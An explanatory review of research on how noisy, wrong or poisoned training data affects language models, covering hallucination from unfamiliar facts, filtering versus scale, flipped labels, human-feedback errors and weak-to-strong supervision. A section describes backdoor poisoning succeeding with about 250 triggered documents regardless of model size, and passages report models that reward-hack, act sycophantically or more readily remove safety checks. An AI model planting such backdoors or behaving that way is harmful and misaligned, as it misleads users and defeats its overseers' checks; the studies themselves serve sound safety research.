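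In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 8,000 Wikipedia facts that the models knew and 8,000 that they didn't, and tested them throughout on other facts they knew. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the models learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the unfamiliar facts. When the training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

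One explanation is that the model learns a habit of guessing from the training, since every example rewards giving an answer whether or not the model knows it. Another is that the new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues argue for a third, that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. To distinguish between these explanations, they made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes.

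The models learned facts about plausible names and facts about random codes perfectly. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts about names, but by no more than four after a million facts about codes. A habit of guessing or a shortage of storage should have done similar damage in both cases.

The researchers also mixed code fragments into the plausible names to vary how much the invented places resembled real ones. Before training, they measured this resemblance as the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activity for invented and real places.

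| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real places | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two code fragments | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one code fragment | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their formula for the interference resembles the one for how a lesson about glue spreads between pages. Learning that one place is in Greece changes the score of answer y for another place by

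η × (u<sub>y</sub> · (u<sub>Greece</sub> − ū)) × (k · k′)

Here η is the learning rate, and k and k′ describe the model's activity for the two places. Each u is the output direction for an answer, and ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The middle term sets how strongly the training example pushes the model towards y. The last term sets how much that push affects the other place, so training on an example about Bergadena can change the model's answer for Milan to Greece, while training on a random code barely affects that answer.

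Developers can limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions, a method called self-distillation. This cut the loss from 15 points to about two, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. If the model needn't learn new facts, developers can update only its attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens. A model trained this way learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and forgot very little.

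The harm from training on unfamiliar facts also depends on how they are mixed with familiar ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies with four kinds of fact: birth year, death year, university and degree subject. When every training example of one kind was about unfamiliar people, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. A few unfamiliar examples did much less harm when the training also included familiar ones of the same kind.

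Dang and colleagues trace the errors to the models' attention. After training on examples about unfamiliar people, a model paid less attention to the name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, regardless of their meaning. Including a few familiar facts near the end of training largely repaired it. This explanation and interference between similar names could both be right, since the experiments measured different parts of the process.

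Whether a fact is new to the model matters more here than whether it is true. Fine-tuning on accurate but obscure biographies could still cause hallucinations. False facts that the model doesn't know can do the same, as with the invented places. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on false documents can also make it harder for a model to distinguish real things from invented ones.

### Which noise leads to which result

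The last column applies each of the four results to the cooking forum. These examples are extrapolations, because none of the experiments trained a model on forum replies about food.

| Result | Training examples that can cause it | On the cooking forum |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on the task | Wrong answers in half or more of the examples, or fewer if they agree | Most replies recommend extra sauce |
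| Confident invention | Facts the model doesn't know, true or false | Replies about obscure local cheeses |
| Changed persona | Fluent bad advice with little good advice on the same subject | A long satirical column of kitchen tips |
| No visible change | A few errors among many good answers, or ordinary human mistakes | One glue joke in a long, sensible thread |

Some datasets have more than one effect. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on 90% wrong financial advice were bad at finance and also gave harmful moral advice. Obtuse replies most resemble the broken human examples in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which changed the model's character very little. Obtuse replies could still lower accuracy by teaching a model to answer a question the user didn't ask.

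A finding of "no visible change" is the least certain result. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on programming answers that cheated, for example by skipping the tests meant to check the code. The trained model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and it was more willing to remove safety checks. Its toxic persona feature was also more active, so internal measurements may reveal changes that a fixed list of questions misses.

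### Whether the datasets are too pure

Most of these experiments used datasets that were far more uniform than ordinary noisy text. A single language model typically wrote thousands of answers in one format, on one subject and with one kind of flaw. Real forum threads mix good advice, bad advice, jokes and arguments, so they are much weaker evidence of a single malicious author.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, including bad medical advice and risky financial tips. They compared each model's internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages before and after fine-tuning. The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added this difference to the finance model's activity and asked for a joke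 about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without access identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models. Broad chat training left little or no such trace.

Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted to whatever all their training examples shared. In one test, adding one ordinary web page for every ten false-fact documents greatly weakened the trace and, in one model, also weakened belief in the false facts. Results from narrow datasets may therefore overstate the effect of the same examples in a varied mixture.

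The objection is strongest for pretraining, where any one kind of bad advice is a tiny part of trillions of varied tokens. It is weaker for fine-tuning, because a company may well train on a few thousand examples from a single supplier. The human-data experiment partly supports the objection, since thousands of real mistakes didn't produce a toxic persona. But those examples differed from the synthetic advice in author, style and subject as well as purity, so purity may not explain the result.

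Conditional misalignment also makes variety in the training data less reassuring for developers. Noise on the web is unevenly mixed, because satirical sites and joke threads are small, uniform collections with a style of their own. They could act like the fish recipes, teaching a model a voice that it uses only when a prompt looks similar. This is useful when a user asks for satire, but it becomes a problem if the cue also appears in sincere prompts, such as the short, casual phrasing of a forum question.

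## Whether larger models and more compute make bad data harmless

On the web, jokes, errors and spam are scattered among a much larger number of ordinary pages. A developer with enough money could skip filtering, train a very large model on everything, and rely on the model to tell good text from bad. This works surprisingly well when the bad text looks different from the good, but there is much less reason to expect it to work for wrong answers to ordinary questions.

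### Training on unfiltered web text

Most filtering experiments fix the amount of training and compare sets of documents. Mohri and colleagues instead asked how good a model could get from a given pool of text if compute were free. They define the value of a dataset D as

L*(D) = min<sub>M, N</sub> loss(D, M, N)

where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. In practice, they increased both until the loss nearly stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

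Their text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of the archive and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main comparison used the smallest sample and five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
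| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a duplicate check and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers measured loss on three cleaner collections, including educational web pages and machine-written textbook-style text, so the test did not favour models trained on raw web pages.

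After 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the sample, the 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text still did worse than the models of that size trained with the four looser filters. With 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. At the smallest compute budgets, unfiltered text gave the worst results.

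The unfiltered sample includes every page the filters kept, so the experiment compares rereading the good pages with adding worse ones. It doesn't show that a bad page is worth as much as a good one. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run repeats thousands of times. To check whether this shortage explained the result, the researchers gave that filter about 100 million tokens. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

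Much of the discarded text was also irrelevant to the test rather than wrong. The English filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, and a page in Portuguese about baking can be accurate without helping much on a test in English. So the result mainly shows that irrelevant text does little harm to a large model with enough training.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already found that unfiltered data can work better than filtered data in long training runs, though for a different kind of model. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept roughly the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit the images.

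Filtering raised a model's average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points when it trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats. After about 450 million pairs, the model trained on unfiltered data did better than the one trained on filtered data, which had by then seen each pair more than 30 times. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In the longest runs, this order reversed.

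Their explanation is that examples lose value with repetition:

b<sub>k</sub> = b × (1/2)<sup>k/τ</sup>

Here b measures how quickly a set of examples reduces the model's error, k is how many times the model has already seen them, and τ is the number of viewings that halves their value. Suppose filtered examples start out twice as valuable as unfiltered ones, the filter keeps a tenth of the pool, and value halves every ten viewings. After about 11 passes through the filtered set, its value has fallen to that of the unfiltered pool, which a model would have gone through only 1.1 times in the same number of training steps. From then on, each step on unfiltered data reduces the error more.

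A developer therefore needs to know how long the training run will be, relative to the supply of text, before choosing a filter. Text was plentiful in the DataComp-LM experiments, where filtering clearly improved results.

For language models, size matters as well as repetition. In Mohri and colleagues' 10-billion-token sample, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about ten passes when the model had a billion parameters, but showed no sign of ever doing so when it had 80 million.

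*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* gives another reason to expect more training to favour unfiltered text. If training were perfect, training on messy text would always be the best way to predict it. Any advantage clean text has in predicting messy text must therefore come from being easier to learn from. This argument concerns only the loss, not whether the model's answers would be true.

### Random strings and shuffled words

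To test more extreme junk, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial text to the 670-million-token sample. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, such as "hqovl" and "bwdws". The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme led to a lower loss than the ordinary sample alone after about 11 billion tokens of training. The researchers expected the most extreme mixture to do the same with more training. Random strings were less useful than shuffled text, but they did less harm as models grew.

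Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words appear together. If we shuffle "The capital of France is Paris", "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other. A model that can detect shuffling can learn this association without learning the scrambled word order.

In one exception, a model trained on twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text did better over whole documents but lost its advantage on the first token of each. Before the first token, nothing indicates whether the document is shuffled, so the model has to average over both kinds. Mohri and colleagues doubt that larger models would avoid this, but they consider it a minor problem because most uses of a model involve more than a few tokens.

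This matters more for a deadpan one-line joke. A model can read the whole joke and still be unable to tell whether it is meant seriously, just as it can't tell whether a page has been shuffled when it hasn't yet read the first word.

### How spare capacity keeps text apart

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text. They prove that this happens in a simple linear model.

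The model has rank r, which means that all the information must pass through r separate channels. The data contain several kinds of text, each with its own rule connecting inputs to outputs. The proof assumes that inputs from different kinds of text never overlap, so it is always possible to tell the kinds apart. The lowest error the model can reach is then

Σ<sub>j=r+1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> σ<sub>j</sub>² + unavoidable noise

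The σ values measure the strength of each pattern in the data, ordered from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns. A pattern is stronger if the text containing it is more common. The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose 30% of the text is recipes and 70% is spam, and each has one pattern unrelated to the other. The squared strengths of the patterns are 0.3 and 0.7. A model with one channel does best by learning the spam pattern, which leaves an error of 0.3, all of it on recipes. Filtering out the spam would free that channel for recipes. A model with two channels learns both patterns, so it gains nothing from filtering.

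The assumption that inputs never overlap excludes the hardest cases. If sincere advice and deadpan jokes respond to the same question in similar words, this kind of model can do no better than average the two answers, weighted by how often each appears. Adding more channels, however many, wouldn't change that average.

### Compute needed for the whole web

Unfiltered text needs more training to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. With a billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, the filtered set, after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes.

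The researchers extrapolated this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. In both extrapolations, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so we can estimate what each extrapolation implies.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens, with repeats | Passes through the pool |
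|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

They cite an estimate of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for pretraining at the frontier, which is about 1/2,000 of the amount needed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives the same figure for xAI's Grok 4 and lists it as the largest known training run.

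Newer compute figures are still below the threshold. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> for those of 2028. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup>, including reinforcement learning, though a reply pointed out that the largest ones could have used more. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore at least 10,000 times below the threshold. Many of them are very capable, so capability is a poor guide to whether a developer can stop filtering.

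Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continues at that rate from the forum estimate for 2026, the largest runs will reach 10<sup>30</sup> operations in about four years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast of 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030.

The threshold is very uncertain. The samples covered only a 15-fold range of sizes, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The loss sometimes began to rise after 100 or more passes, so in some cases unfiltered text may never catch up. All the models were dense (every parameter is active for every token), and none had post-training. Adding good synthetic text could also raise the threshold, because developers would take longer to run out of good text.

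Developers can already reach the threshold for small collections. Ten passes through 10 billion tokens with a billion-parameter model take about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly a millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer with a specialised archive of that size should at least test whether filtering still helps.

### Familiar questions with wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text with a wrong continuation. They think language models tolerate unfamiliar text very well, but they expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it is trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough.

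They illustrate this with a simplified model that answers a question by a vote among its training examples, in which examples more similar to the question count for more. Let q be the right answer's share of the vote before filtering. Let f<sub>right</sub> and f<sub>wrong</sub> be the shares of right and wrong examples that a filter keeps, weighted in the same way. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

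−ln(q + (1 − q) × f<sub>wrong</sub> / f<sub>right</sub>)

In the example of 100 replies about sliding cheese, dropping the 40 recognised glue jokes raises the right answer's share from 45% to 75%. If all the replies count equally, the loss falls by 0.51. If 94% of the replies had already been correct, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.06. If the wrong answers are more fluent, a filter could keep a larger share of them than of the right ones, which would do harm in either case.

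The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. A more capable model can help only by changing which examples count as similar, for instance by giving little weight to joke threads when the question is sincere.

The need for filtering therefore depends on how often web pages give wrong answers. Mohri and colleagues made a small count using exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark. They searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, then had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither. The last column gives the percentage of refuting pages among those that either supported or refuted the answer.

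| Subject | Supporting pages, average | Refuting pages, average | Share refuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

Most pages did neither. Among the rest, errors were rare enough for the right answer to win easily, even if every error agreed.

This is reasonable evidence about textbook facts with distinctive keywords, which the researchers chose to look for. It provides little evidence about questions that attract myths and jokes, because few people joke about medical genetics or share a misconception about a named gene. The count also relied on one small model's judgement. Mohri and colleagues describe the count as very brief, and accept that a model trained on the whole pool would probably learn some inaccuracies in rare cases.

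### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed number of bad documents do not become less harmful as the training set grows, even though they make up a smaller share of the text. The documents were deliberately poisoned to make a model misbehave when a particular trigger phrase appears.

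The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. At every size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was therefore no better protected than the smallest, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text.

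The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the effect, but slowly.

These results concern triggered behaviour, so they don't show that 250 pages could teach a model a false claim. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so a model learns little from it about how to respond to the phrase. By contrast, a larger crawl contains more pages about the capital of France, nearly all of them correct.

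Diluting bad text with more data works less well for questions that serious pages rarely discuss, such as how many rocks to eat. It also works poorly against popular myths, because a bigger crawl collects more copies of the myth as well as more corrections.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, larger size protected models inconsistently against flipped review labels, and not at all against the false facts that Slocum and colleagues tested. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would apply to bad examples as well as good ones.

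Wrong examples also override a model's existing knowledge more easily in fine-tuning than in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this with a task in which a model reads a list of steps and judges whether they lead back to the starting point. In one version, the correct answers were reversed, so "yes" meant no. Examples in the prompt mostly failed to teach the reversed answers, while fine-tuning did much better. Fine-tuning the model on prompts that included other examples worked best.

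### Wrong labels in the prompt

Larger models have generally been more likely to follow wrong labels in prompts. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, with some or all of the labels flipped. They then had the models label new examples and scored those labels against the true answers, so a score well below 50% means that a model has learned the flipped rule.

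Flipping the labels had little effect on small models. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a large model at the time, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Size wasn't the only factor, since the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below guessing.

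Newer small open models behave like the small models in that study. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eight flipped examples cut the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one set of film reviews from 90.4% to 47.4%, so the examples confused the model without teaching it the reverse rule.

The paper also reports that models "override" the meaning of labels exactly 0% of the time, but this number is meaningless. To count as an override, an answer would have to match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

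In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) reproduced the effect of size within one model family, Qwen3, and looked for its cause inside the models. They gave each model 12 examples labelled with meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two words. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability the model gives to the label that the examples call for minus the log-probability it gives to the other label. When the words are swapped, a positive margin means the model follows the examples against the words' meanings.

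Comparing the two versions separates two influences on the answer:

pull of the examples = (normal margin + swapped margin) / 2

pull of the words' meaning = (normal margin − swapped margin) / 2

| Parameters | Normal margin | Swapped margin | Pull of examples | Pull of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
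| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two influences cancel out. Both grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. A margin of 1.05 means the 8-billion-parameter model assigns the swapped label almost three times the probability of the sensible one.

Gao and Gao traced part of this to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads copy labels from matching examples, and others suppress the influence of the words' ordinary meanings. By removing heads one at a time, they found that each group's combined effect was stronger in the largest model than in the smallest. Post-training multiplied the influence of both the labels and the ordinary meanings by about 2.5 in the 4-billion-parameter model, so the balance between them barely changed.

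Following the examples in a prompt is useful when a user wants to redefine a label, but harmful when the examples are wrong. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish these cases. Each of its 3,500 prompts contains several examples that follow a false rule in a subject such as physics or history. The wording hints that the rule is, for example, somebody's personal theory, and the final question asks for the real answer. The main score is the share of real answers among responses that gave either the real answer or the one the false rule predicts.

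The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model is 23 times the size of the smallest one. It scored 72.3% on a general test of learning from examples, compared with 44.9% for the smallest, but its share of real answers was slightly lower, at 24.1% compared with 27.6%. Several frontier models from 2026 had a higher share, but only one gave the real answer more often than the false one.

| Model | Share of real answers |
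|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

The worked examples caused most of the harm. For the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the false theory raised it by 7.5.

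Fine-tuning helped or hurt depending on the training examples. Two existing methods that train models to follow examples in a prompt lowered the share of real answers by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues then trained models on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, where the rule in the examples applied in only one prompt. This raised the share of real answers by about 9 points on average, and the models got better at learning from valid examples. Changing the training data therefore made models harder to mislead without making them larger.

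## Errors in human feedback and labels

After pretraining, developers rely on people to show a model what a good answer looks like. Those people can also make mistakes, such as misreading a question or missing a joke. Their labels are few compared with the text of a web crawl, so there are fewer correct examples to outweigh each error.

### Where people's judgements enter

Models learn from people's judgements through demonstrations (answers to imitate), choices between two answers, and reference answers that a checker uses to give rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows a hypothetical error in each for the question about cheese sliding off a pizza.

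| Kind of feedback | Carelessness | Misunderstanding | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The writer types "more sauce" instead of "less sauce" | The writer explains how to keep the lid off the cheese | The writer submits the glue joke |
| Choice between two answers | The labeller clicks without reading | The labeller prefers the answer about the lid | The labeller takes the glue joke literally, or picks it for being funny |
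| Reward from a checker | The reference answer contains a typing error | The reference answers a different question | The reference comes from a joke thread |

A bad demonstration directly trains the model to produce the wrong words. People's choices between answers usually train a reward model, which then scores far more answers than people could read, so a mistake it learns from those choices affects all of those scores.

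### What flips and biases do to a preference

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

The probability P that a labeller prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of A's reward minus B's. P is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as the difference grows. The difference therefore equals ln(P / (1 − P)). If 80% of careful labellers prefer "use less sauce" to "add more sauce", the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

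Now suppose that 20% of the labels flip at random. The developer sees a vote for the better answer if a correct vote stays the same or a wrong one flips, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The measured difference in reward falls to 0.75. The preference's distance from 50% shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18, a factor of 0.6. This matches the factor of 1 − 2e in Angluin and Laird's customs example, with e at 20%.

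A labeller who clicks without reading is right half the time, so it takes 40% careless clicks to produce 20% flips.

A bias shared by all the labellers works differently from random errors. If they all like confident answers, they in effect add a fixed amount to the score of whichever answer sounds more confident. The table compares randomly flipping 20% of the labels with a bias that adds one unit of reward to the worse answer's score.

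| True preference for the better answer | True difference | With random flips | Measured difference | With shared bias | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 36% | −0.59 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 | 87% | 1.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 97% | 3.60 |

Random flips shrink every difference, large ones most, but leave the better answer ahead. At this flip rate no measured difference can exceed 1.39, so the reward model could barely distinguish a disastrous answer from a bad one. The bias shifts every difference by the same amount, which reverses the closest comparison. Collecting more labels would not undo either effect.

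Natarajan and colleagues showed that a developer who knows the error rates can correct for randomly flipped labels. Correcting for a bias that labellers share requires knowing which answers it favours and by how much.

Agreement between labellers is a poor guide to bias. If 80% of careful labellers prefer one answer, two of them will agree 68% of the time. Random labelling errors can lower that to 56%, while a shared bias of four units towards the wrong answer raises it to 87%.

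### How often labels are wrong

Some of the best recent figures on human error come from a task with checkable answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. The checkers disputed only two corrections, so most of the errors were probably mistakes that a careful second reader would catch rather than differences of opinion.

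Zhu and Kang then used reinforcement learning to train five models on the original labels and on the corrected ones. Training on the original labels lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

Other datasets have fewer errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in rewards. It cites error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on individual steps of maths solutions.

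Preference labels are harder to audit, because two people can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong. Adding models as judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine frontier models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Strong models with weaker supervisors

As models improve, they may come to know more than the people who label their training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this situation with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the design, researchers first fine-tune the small model on correct labels. The small model then labels new examples, and the researchers fine-tune a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model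 on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. In the 2023 experiments, a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap.

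That result favours the view that capability is the limit. However, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the recovered share fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. This is worrying because people supervising a model far more capable than themselves would be at the low end of that range.

Later work examines why a student doesn't just copy its supervisor's errors, since training rewards it for copying them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by what they assume: that the student has more capacity than its supervisor, that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or that researchers stop training before it absorbs the errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that theoretical work has shown a student can improve on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's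 mistakes, and that its gains are larger when the two disagree more.

Random labeling mistakes are the hardest for a model to learn, because no simple rule reproduces them. If the supervisor instead labels every review containing "great" as sincere, even the sarcastic ones, the model can easily learn that rule.

Two papers describe limits on how far a student model can overcome its supervisor's errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a simple regression model whose data contain a misleading pattern. With enough labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor if the pattern is present to the same degree in both models' data, but if the degree differs, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor must be accurate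 and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that the student must not be trained so much that it overfits the supervisor's labels.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on a supervisor's labels still perform worse than those trained on correct labels. The paper treats this as a data selection problem, in which the developer tries to predict which of the supervisor's labels are right, so even in this line of research part of the remedy is to clean the data. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student when the new examples differ from the ones the supervisor learned from.

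*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with some correct labels replaced by the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% wrong labels, while Llama got worse once half were wrong. On maths, Llama's reward during training rose almost equally fast regardless of the share of wrong labels, so it was learning wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

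Zhu and Kang also used a model's own wrong answers as labels, and found that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with clean labels.

### Labels that a model gives itself

If a model is already more accurate than its labellers, a developer might be able to train it without their labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this using internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

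1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. Where labels contradict each other, the method keeps the most probable consistent set. Two different answers to the same sum, for instance, can't both be correct.
3. The method splits the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the others and uses that copy to relabel the group.
4. It removes new contradictions, trains the model on the merged labels and repeats the process.

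*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that coherence optimization and several related methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It also proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the data well. This condition is hard to meet for popular myths. A model that has learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, along with the usual explanation about worn joints, can produce labels that are perfectly coherent but wrong.

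A simpler method uses reinforcement learning to reward any answer that matches the model's own most common answer. This can work surprisingly well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This is possible because most rewards can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and is always wrong, giving 12 twice and eight other answers once each. The method wrongly rewards the two 12s but correctly gives the other eight answers no reward.

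As training makes the answers more alike, more of them match the wrong majority. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose and then collapsed. Removing the problems whose majority answer was wrong stabilised training, which is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse.

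In another experiment in the survey, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose the problems at random.

### When consistency entrenches a flaw

A model's flaws can also be consistent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four flaws. They then applied seven methods of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs when the prompt or sampling method changes. The table covers the five methods in which the model generates its own training labels, for example by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft.

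| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how somebody scores the work) | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% |

The sycophantic models learned to agree with the user by training on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, like those in Wichers and colleagues' experiment. Consistency training usually strengthened this tendency.

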